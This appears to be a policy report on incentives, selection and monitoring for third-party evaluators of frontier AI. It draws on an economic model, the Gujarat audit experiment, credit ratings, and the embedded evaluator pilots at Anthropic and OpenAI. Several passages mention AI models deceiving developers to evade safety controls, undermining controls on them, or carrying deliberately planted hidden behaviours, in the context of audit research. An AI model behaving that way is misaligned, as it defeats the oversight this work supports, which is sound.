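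The figure of 2.78 needs checking because the journal's appendix reports simulations in which a payment of 2 already encourages high-quality evaluation when companies are unsafe. By the journal's own payoff table, a high-quality evaluator paid 2 would earn 2 × 0.36 − 1, a loss of 0.28, and would do better to lower its standards. The 2023 preprint by Bova et al. doesn't resolve the discrepancy, since it has the same squared payoff and no appendix. My guess is that the simulation used the plain detection rate, which would make the threshold 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and explain the result at 2. The example is also an odd choice for showing unsafe companies, because its disaster risk of 0.8 is just above the dilemma zone, in a range where companies mostly choose safety without help. The main results at 1.2 hold either way, but a government that wanted to pay 2 could not tell from the published model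 whether it would be overregulating.

### How good the evaluators should be

Better detection leads companies to choose safety at lower levels of disaster risk, which can be lower than is desirable. The table shows the lowest risk at which companies choose safety under evaluators with different detection rates. It uses the formulas from Bova et al., with the missing s restored and the cost of precautions left out.

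| Evaluator's detection rate | Speed advantage 1.5 | Speed advantage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Best threshold for the companies together | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Bova et al. report that a rate of around 0.6 fits best, and the formulas give about 0.65. At a rate of 0.8 and a speed advantage of 1.5, companies take precautions even if there is no risk.

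This ideal rate depends on what happens to companies that get caught. The table assumes that they slow to half the speed of a safe company. If the government shut them out of the race completely, a detection rate of about 0.45 would be enough. If it only slowed them to the speed of a safe company, evaluators would need a rate of about 0.83. Evaluators of new technology will probably have low detection rates, which is a reason for strong punishment. But Bova et al. doubt that any government could bar a powerful company from its own market. They cite Microsoft, which lost legal battles over its anti-competitive behaviour and still operates in the same markets.

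If companies can't see how good their evaluator is, punishing them more harshly also leads evaluators to check less, as in the inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which this happened, though potential offenders also responded to punishment more than the theory predicts. So tougher penalties on companies may still reduce unsafe behaviour, even if evaluators put in less effort.

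Detection is not close to being too good for frontier systems. If it ever became so, government could tell evaluators to skip some evaluations at random, as with airport spot checks. Bova et al. prefer lighter restrictions on the companies, which would still have to fix whatever the evaluator found.

### Adding up the benefits

To compare payments, Bova et al. average the change in welfare over speed advantages from 1 to 5 and disaster risks from 0 to 1, treating every combination as equally likely. Expected welfare jumps once the payment passes 1, because high-quality evaluators can then earn enough from conditionally safe companies to stay in business. If the payment is much higher, overregulation lowers welfare again.

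The equal weighting matters a lot here because about 60% of those combinations lie below the dilemma zone, where evaluation can only slow companies down, and only about 27% lie inside it. An official who thinks that frontier AI is dangerous should not weight them all equally. Bova et al. note that if faster development is also riskier, far more of the probability falls inside the zone.

When Bova et al. add harm to outsiders equal to, for example, 20% of the benefit of getting new AI capabilities as soon as possible, larger payments and higher detection rates become worthwhile, and overregulation stops being an important concern. They also consider disasters that hurt every AI company, such as one that provokes a government backlash. Including these disasters enlarges the dilemma zone but also makes companies easier to deter.

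For frontier AI, harm to outsiders seems to be the main reason to have evaluators. Payments calculated from an economic model that omits this harm will be too small.

### Changing the other assumptions

The cost gap has the largest effect on the results. If the gap is larger than the payment, vigilant payments can't sustain high-quality evaluation. If there is no gap, high-quality evaluation becomes normal everywhere, including where the risks are too low to justify it.

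The scheme is less effective when the AI industry is concentrated. With only about ten companies, high-quality evaluators become rarer in the dilemma zone and more common where risks are low. Bova et al. conclude that evaluation might then be too weak to protect society from large companies' systems. Slower learning also makes the scheme less effective, because everyone's behaviour becomes noisier.

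Bova et al. also tried paying part of the money as bounties. The scheme collapsed with 20% in bounties but still worked, slightly less well, with 10%. They take this as a warning against mixing the two incentives, but the problem may only be that the 20% bounty left too little for the vigilant payment. Out of a total of 1.2, a 20% bounty leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, which is less than the cost gap of 1, while a 10% bounty leaves 1.08, which covers it. At this total, the scheme should fail once bounties take more than a sixth of the money. With a total of 1.5, government could pay 20% in bounties and still have a vigilant payment of 1.2.

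A bounty on top of an adequate vigilant payment would help even where companies are always unsafe, since it rewards good evaluators for catching them. It becomes harmful if low-quality evaluators can also catch some unsafe behaviour, because they would then earn bounties from behaviour that their own low standards had encouraged. Government would have to raise the vigilant payment to compensate. The problem of exaggerated findings would also remain.

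Government can also try to rely less on the payment. Bova et al. suggest voluntary safety agreements between companies, which evaluators would help enforce. Companies would sign only when they expected to gain from safety themselves, so such agreements carry little risk of overregulation but don't account for harm to outsiders.

### Penalties for evaluators

Bova et al. also test a penalty for evaluators that fail to prevent a disaster. A large enough penalty eliminates low-quality evaluation at all but the lowest levels of risk. This penalty can be much smaller than the one needed to sway an AI company, because an evaluator doesn't stand to win the race.

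But a penalty can also drive away the evaluators that government wants to keep. Suppose again that one company in ten has an unsafe system without knowing it, and that each missed problem has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A high-quality evaluator, which misses 40% of problems, then pays the penalty for 2.4% of the companies it evaluates, compared with 6% for a low-quality evaluator, which misses every problem. With a payment of 1.2, the penalty has to reach about 26 before high-quality evaluation is more profitable than low-quality evaluation. At that level both kinds of evaluator lose about 0.47 per company, and any that can break even elsewhere will leave.

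Raising the payment to 1.7 solves this, because high-quality evaluators then just about break even and low-quality ones lose money. Without a penalty, the same situation required a payment of 16.7. However, the evaluator has to be able to pay 26 times the cost gap, and a small nonprofit would go bankrupt before paying that much. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making AI developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. An insurer is much more likely than a small nonprofit to be able to pay for its mistakes.

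A negligence test that reliably excused evaluators for careful work would also help, because good evaluators would then never pay the penalty. A payment of 1.2 would keep them in business, and a penalty of about 16 would make low quality less profitable. Bova et al. suggest that evaluators should escape large fines if they did everything they could and did not mislead anyone about how confident to be. They warn that without this protection, nobody might take part in the market.

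### Comparing private evaluators with a government agency

Government could regulate AI companies directly instead of making these payments. Bova et al. assume a government regulator with the same detection rate of 0.6 and find that it reduces risk more than private evaluators do, because its quality never drops. They report that it eliminates the dilemma zone. (Restoring the missing s leaves a small part of the zone, from 0.33 to 0.41 at a speed advantage of 1.5.) But the regulator also catches and slows companies when the risk is too low to justify it, and the loss of welfare is much larger than under private evaluators.

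Private evaluators do better in this comparison because their business can fail. When they can't deter companies or catch all the unsafe ones, they lose their payments and stop investing. Bova et al. describe this as a failsafe for a government that doesn't know how risky the technology is.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the agency always tests at the same quality and always slows the companies it catches. A real agency could concentrate on the riskiest systems, publish a finding without punishing anyone, or do too little. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), a related model, government regulators choose whether to act. They stop overseeing AI companies when oversight becomes too expensive, and are more likely to act when neglect would damage their reputation. In *Trust AI regulation*, another evolutionary model, safe AI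 depends on giving regulators an incentive to regulate effectively. An agency that can adjust its effort won't behave like the one in the comparison, but it won't necessarily match its effort to the level of risk.

The failsafe is also flawed, because private evaluators stop testing when companies can't be deterred, which isn't always when society has little to lose. The two conditions happen to coincide when the detection rate is about 0.65 and only the companies' winnings count. If detection is much worse, evaluators also stop testing in much of the dilemma zone. If a disaster would mostly hurt outsiders, companies ignore that harm when they decide how to behave, so evaluators can stop testing the systems that society most wants tested.

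The comparison also assumes that government learns of every miss, and leaves out the cost of finding them. Bova et al. accept that vigilant payments require a government that understands the latest AI systems and can monitor companies independently. Government would therefore need much of the agency's expertise anyway. Bova et al. describe private evaluators and government regulation as complements.

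### Estimating the real cost gap

To turn these units into money, an official needs to know how much more it costs to test a frontier system than to review its paperwork. Salaries are the easiest part of that cost to find. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement, which closed in September 2026, offers £65,000 to £145,000. That includes a technical allowance of £25,150 to £70,395 on top of civil-service base pay, which gives a rough idea of the extra cost of scarce expertise. Pay is higher in America, where METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advertisement offers $286,000 to $503,000 to people who run its tests. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs.

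Computing costs vary much more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research project spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine sets of tasks. Running them eight times to measure the models' reliability would cost about $320,000. One run of PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. *Video2World* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build interactive worlds from videos, reports costs for newer models of about $14 per task for Claude Fable 5.1 and $6 for GPT-6 Astra. Eight runs of its 222 tasks with Fable 5.1 would cost about $25,000.

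The estimate below uses these prices for one evaluation of one company. The staff time is half a person-year, roughly what METR spent on its autumn assessment of Anthropic. The low computing figure covers eight runs of a test like Video2World. The high figure adds eight runs of PaperBench and one model's share of the $320,000. The $30,000 for reviewing documents is an assumption.

| | Low | High |
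|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | $143,000 | $252,000 |
| Computing | $25,000 | $136,000 |
| Minus the cost of a document review | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Cost gap | $138,000 | $358,000 |

With the same 20% margin as in the model, the vigilant payment would be about $166,000 to $430,000 per company. If low-quality evaluators caught half of all unsafe behaviour, the payment would be about $221,000 to $573,000.

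A government that wanted to be sure of covering the gap might pay $360,000. If the true gap were only $138,000, that payment would be 2.6 times the gap, which is just low enough to keep the failsafe under the journal's payoff table but well above the threshold of 1.67. The discrepancy in the appendix could therefore matter in practice. When the harm to outsiders is large, though, paying too little is the worse mistake, because good evaluation collapses if the payment is below the minimum.

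The estimate leaves out the cost of developing tests, which an evaluator has to pay however many clients it has. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, suggests that thorough and timely evaluation may cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. An evaluator that spends $3 million a year needs $500,000 from each client if it has six, and $100,000 if it has thirty. Since only a few companies build frontier systems, each client's payment may have to be large. Government could reduce it by paying for shared tests.

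The computing figures are probably too low for the hardest tests. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that an AI agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. When the institute raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of hacking task that the best models could reliably complete rose from about 2 hours to 14. An evaluator that uses too few tokens could therefore miss a dangerous ability even with excellent staff. Evaluators have few ways to make such tests cheaper. According to Hugging Face, researchers can shrink older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models correctly, but they can shrink tests of agents by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

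Evaluators need some things that a payment can't buy, such as time with the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get days instead of weeks with a new model, often through a single connection that has usage limits and is shared with other testers. A larger payment would not raise these testers' detection rate unless the companies also gave them more time.

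The gap also depends on what AI companies are willing to pay. If they pay more for an evaluator with a good reputation, government can pay less. Bova et al. think companies are likely to pay more to evaluators they expect to be lenient, in which case government has to make up the difference.

An official could ask several evaluators to quote separately for a document review and for full testing, and could check the quotes against salaries and computing bills. Competition would make evaluators less tempted to inflate their quotes. If the bills for good work are very high, government may be able to tell from them which evaluators are doing it, as Bova et al. point out, and could then pay those evaluators directly. Past bills will probably understate future costs, however, because METR acknowledges in its advertisement that its evaluations do not yet consistently have the scale, reliability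 and speed needed for a formal role in regulation.

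## Deciding who selects and pays the evaluator

An AI company that chooses its own evaluator can outweigh the vigilant payment for finding problems by rehiring evaluators that keep quiet. Suppose companies rehire lenient evaluators 90% of the time and those known for reporting problems 50% of the time. On average, a lenient evaluator can then expect nine more contracts and a strict one only one. If each contract earns a profit of 0.2, as in the main example from Bova et al., a strict reputation costs the evaluator 1.6 in future profits. An evaluator that keeps quiet risks losing only the vigilant payment of 1.2, so silence is more profitable even if the government is certain to find out.

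Government could raise the evaluator's payment, or take away the licence of an evaluator that hid a problem. It could also stop the company from choosing its own evaluator.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is for the company to select and pay the evaluator. This costs the government nothing, and the company often knows which specialists its system needs. But an evaluator that reports bad news may lose the next contract and any other business it does with the company. Honest reporting benefits the evaluator only if a reputation for honesty brings in other clients, which requires most clients to want an honest evaluator.

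Alternatively, the company can pay into a pool that the government uses to pay an evaluator it chooses. The evaluator then doesn't lose future work by reporting problems, as long as the government ignores past findings when it assigns the next job. But the evaluator also isn't paid more for good work unless the government uses the pool to reward accuracy. The company can still offer the evaluator a bribe or a job.

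If the government pays the evaluator from taxes, the company has no direct control over the evaluator's income, but politicians do, and they may not welcome a finding that delays a product or drives away investment.

The last option is to charge the industry. A levy is a compulsory charge on every company in a sector, while a user fee pays for a particular service, such as a licence or a product review. An evaluator funded by a fixed levy loses little by reporting bad news, but one funded by user fees needs companies to keep applying, which matters most if they can apply elsewhere. Even a levy is fragile because there are so few frontier AI companies. If five companies pay equal shares and one leaves, the evaluator loses a fifth of its income.

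### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who selects and pays the evaluator comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

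The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the other rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

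For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly assigned 233 to the new arrangement, leaving 240 under the old one.

Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The money came from a central pool they had raised for the study, so the test was closer to outside funding than to a pool the plants paid into. Technical staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.

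The arrangement ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average payment stayed at 45,000 rupees.

To measure the effect, the researchers sent the same checkers to some of the plants under the old arrangement, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because very clean results would have looked suspicious. Auditors under the new arrangement were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of 80%.

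A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements, they still found more honest reporting under the new rules, so a lack of skill was not the old system's main problem.

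Higher pay alone can't explain the change. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the new fee was only 21,000 above the old average price. Without back-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee, kept inventing readings and made more money. Flat payments have the same problem in Bova et al.'s model.

### How far Gujarat supports vigilant payments

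The back-checks and accuracy pay resemble a vigilant incentive because every auditor got paid, but those whose reports failed an independent check got less. Unlike the vigilant payment in the model, accuracy pay gave auditors no reason to protect themselves by reporting every plant as dirty. But the scoring formula averaged errors across pollutants, so overstating one could cancel out understating another.

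The payments fit the model less well. The least accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees less than the most accurate, which is not enough to justify spending 26,000 on proper work. Auditors probably also feared that the regulator would decertify them or that they would lose their place in the scheme. Duflo and colleagues consider such fears plausible, although they had announced no penalties for poor work in the first year.

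The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new arrangement got the whole package. Separating the effects would have required other groups of plants, such as one with randomly assigned auditors but no back-checks. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that accuracy pay helped in its own right, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

They also argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, back-checks would be a weak incentive, because auditors known for leniency would keep getting work. Higher pay without checks leaves room for bribes. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. A government that copied only the cheapest part should not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

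The package is harder to copy for frontier AI. Pollution has legal limits and standard instruments, so a second visit can show whether the first auditor was roughly right. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms, and more wanted to join than the researchers needed. If only three organisations can test an AI system for biological risks, random assignment has few to choose from, and one of the three may already be working for the company.

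### Ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once made their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Standard & Poor's switch to charging issuers as a natural experiment, comparing its ratings with Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase appeared among bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the agency had more reason to please the issuer.

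The comparison is persuasive because Moody's ratings of the same bonds help to rule out changes in the economy as the explanation. It doesn't prove that the earlier, lower ratings were more accurate, but other research points the same way. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

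Going back to having users pay the evaluator would be difficult for AI. Users could share a safety evaluation with people who haven't paid for it, just as investors can share a credit rating. An honest evaluation of a frontier system would also benefit many people who never buy anything from the company.

### Regulators that live on fees

Public regulators can have a similar problem when their income comes from the companies they oversee. American banks can choose between a state and a federal charter. State supervisors usually collect fees from the banks they charter, and they lose that income when a bank switches to a federal charter.

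*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied state-chartered banks, which state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Both use the same rating scale, and a bank can't choose which one examines it next. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. States whose supervisors were more lenient by this measure also had more bank failures.

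The fixed schedule makes it unlikely that federal supervisors simply examined worse banks. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of fees, because state and federal supervisors also differ in their resources, and state officials may worry more about how a bank failure would affect the local economy.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's drug reviews, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

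However, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved at that point had higher rates of later safety problems, such as withdrawals and severe warnings.

A drug company pays the application fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, so the agency keeps the fee after a single rejection. The industry's influence comes more from the conditions attached to the money. An AI levy could avoid this problem if it didn't oblige the evaluator to finish by a company's launch date. Long delays also have drawbacks, since patients gain from faster approval of a good drug and users would gain from faster release of a good AI system. But a missed danger in a frontier system could harm far more people than those who chose to use it.

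### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that outside evaluators would work inside their offices. Both companies chose the evaluators themselves.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. Anthropic can redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that there are redactions and whether its findings depend on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's autumn assessment removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

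METR had earlier worked under stricter terms that let Anthropic block an entire review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the company's safety case under those terms. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. In the later assessment, Anthropic had no veto but redacted heavily.

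The difference probably comes from access. The earlier, lighter review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later team saw much more information that a competitor would want. An evaluator's formal right to publish is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence the public will see. METR did, however, publicly disagree with Anthropic about the July models.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Accenture, a large consulting firm, does. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) sets out a plan for Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying directly while saying the money should come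 from a pool or from government. Anthropic says it is doing so because neither source exists yet.

Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic has since written that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing this contract, and Anthropic would not want to lose such a big customer. But a very critical report could put a lot of business at risk for both companies.

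OpenAI's programme began with a promise in September by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give independent evaluators employee-like access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published four areas and seven principles for their work that month, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

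Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. The announcement states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

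The table compares Transluce's terms with METR's at Anthropic. The least certain entry is who can end METR's arrangement. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at its own discretion, but wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the current arrangement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team |
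| Who pays | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies tokens, equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and workspace |
| Who can redact | Anthropic can remove non-public information but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, according to Gyges | It ends after six weeks, and any further access needs OpenAI's agreement |

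Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Under the same terms, Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee who mentions a hidden problem may therefore help Apollo decide where to look, but Apollo still has to find the evidence.

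Critics think these limits are too tight. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

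Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on METR and Transluce, but both still depend on developers for access. Short pilots increase that dependence because the evaluator soon has to ask for another. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details.

Government could reduce the pressure on evaluators without spending money by legally requiring developers to give them access for a fixed period. It could also require evaluators to send their full reports to a public regulator. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is not a government body. In Gujarat, the regulator received the auditor's report even under the old arrangement.

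### Capture and lenient evaluators

An evaluator is "captured" when it starts to put the interests of the companies it examines above the public's. This can happen without bribes or threats. Few people understand frontier AI, and many of them know each other. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

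The prospect of a job can also bias an evaluator. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, these analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies did, but they did not inflate their ratings of other companies.

Future employers may also value toughness. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the American securities regulator. Its main results suggest that the prospect of private jobs made the lawyers enforce the rules more aggressively, since this let them show their skill. The two studies are compatible because the analysts were joining the companies they had judged, while many of the lawyers went to law firms that wanted good litigators.

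AI evaluators often have a conflict of interest because the companies they test are also obvious places for them to work. Banning evaluators from joining those companies would make recruitment harder and keep out people who know how the companies operate. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have tested seems more reasonable. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols for assessors.

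A company can also try to buy the whole evaluator, which waiting periods for individual staff would not prevent. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but few evaluators will get an offer that large.

One argument for licensing many competing evaluators is that a company would find it harder to capture them all than to capture a single one. Government can compare their findings and drop an evaluator that has become too friendly to the company.

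The counterargument is that a company that chooses its own evaluator only has to find one lenient evaluator, not capture all ten. Suppose each of the ten independently has a 10% chance of being lenient. There is then a 65% chance that at least one is lenient, and a company that shops around can hire that one. If the government assigns evaluators at random, the company's chance of getting a lenient one stays at 10%, however many there are.

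Competition among evaluators is more likely to protect the public when someone other than the company chooses the evaluator. Under Gujarat's old system, where companies chose their own auditors, dozens of audit firms competed on price and, it seems, on leniency.

A government that assigns evaluators at random could still let a company object, with reasons, and then randomly assign another qualified evaluator. A company might have a good reason to refuse an evaluator that also works for a rival, and Transluce accepts that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest. Without a limit on objections, though, the company could keep refusing until it got the evaluator it wanted.

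## Finding out what the evaluator missed

Government can take back a vigilant payment only if it learns that the evaluator missed something. Otherwise, an evaluator that did no real testing keeps the money, even if the company had no say in choosing the evaluator. Bova et al. assume that government discovers every miss. This report's own calculation, below, drops that assumption.

### What poor monitoring costs

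Let g be the payment and m the probability that government discovers a miss. Suppose that low-quality evaluators detect nothing and that companies are safe only under a high-quality evaluator. As before, a high-quality evaluator earns g minus the cost gap. But a low-quality evaluator now loses the payment only when government finds out, so it earns g × (1 − m) on average. High quality is more profitable when

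g > cost gap / m

The dollar figures use the earlier estimate of a cost gap of $138,000 to $358,000.

| Chance of discovering a miss | Minimum payment, in cost gaps | Minimum payment per company |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $138,000 to $358,000 |
| 50% | 2 | $276,000 to $716,000 |
| 25% | 4 | $552,000 to $1.4 million |
| 10% | 10 | $1.4 million to $3.6 million |

With the usual 20% margin, a government that discovers a quarter of the evaluator's misses pays 4.8 cost gaps per company. Discovering half would save it 2.4 cost gaps per company, so better monitoring is worth buying if it costs less than that. The first improvements in monitoring are the most valuable, since going from half of the misses to all of them would save only another 1.2 cost gaps.

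Fully evaluating every company a second time would cost about 1.2 cost gaps per company. Suppose the second evaluation revealed 60% of the first evaluator's misses, and incident reports independently revealed 25%. Together they would reveal 70%. The payment could then fall to about 1.7 cost gaps, making the total 2.9 instead of 4.8.

One argument for the larger payment is that monitoring uses up scarce specialists, while a payment only transfers money. Government could recover most of that money through an entry fee, as Becker and Stigler suggested for police. But a larger payment doesn't help government learn which systems are dangerous, and it works only if officials know m fairly well. If they pay 4.8 in the belief that m is 25% and it is really 20%, the payment falls short of the minimum of 5 and good evaluation no longer pays.

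Government can also blame high-quality evaluators by mistake. If m is the chance that a low-quality evaluator loses its payment and f is the chance that a high-quality one does, the minimum payment is the cost gap divided by m − f. With m at 25% and f at 5%, the minimum is 5 times the cost gap. With f at 15%, it is 10 times. If both kinds of evaluator are equally likely to lose their payment, no payment is large enough.

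### Incident reports

Incident reports mostly reveal what an evaluator missed after someone has been hurt. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. According to the National Law Review, the law also covers cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around safety controls. Reports of these cases are more useful because they could expose a miss before it does any harm.

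From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries of these incidents, but the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that they will be anonymous and aggregated. Outsiders therefore won't be able to trace an incident to an evaluator, though state officials could if they knew who had tested the system.

Older public records have a similar gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of tangible harm but did not track near misses, and proposed that developers report near misses to government too.

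An incident can also make a sound evaluation look like a miss, because the system the public used may differ from the one the evaluator tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine AI companies, describes "configuration drift", in which a company changes the system around a model after the test. For example, the company might relax a filter or give the model a new tool.

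### Repeat tests

A second evaluator can check within weeks for problems the first one missed, and can do so before release if the company allows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this as one way for an official "auditor of auditors" to check quality, and says the second evaluator should get the same access as the first. The Gujarat back-checks did this for pollution readings, where a second measurement was fairly easy to interpret.

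Tests of AI systems are much noisier. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent searched for hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. With its best tool, it succeeded in 58% of attempts. If two equally good evaluators each had an independent 58% chance of finding a flaw, one would find it and the other would miss it about 49% of the time. Missing a flaw that another evaluator found is therefore only weak evidence of carelessness.

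The flaws an agent finds also depend on its tools. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a planted bias about animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it found the bias in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. A government should therefore have someone repeat an evaluator's tests to check that the work was done as described, and hire someone who uses different methods to find what the evaluator missed.

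The overlap between two evaluators' findings also gives an estimate of the first evaluator's detection rate. Suppose the second evaluator reports 15 flaws, 10 of which the first also reported. This suggests that the first evaluator detects about 67% of flaws. The estimate will be too high if both use similar methods, because they will tend to miss the same flaws.

### Blind tests with planted flaws

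Government can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving evaluators a model in which it has deliberately planted a flaw. It would send the model as an ordinary job, so the evaluator would not know it was a test. Government could then measure directly how often evaluators detect such flaws, without waiting for harm.

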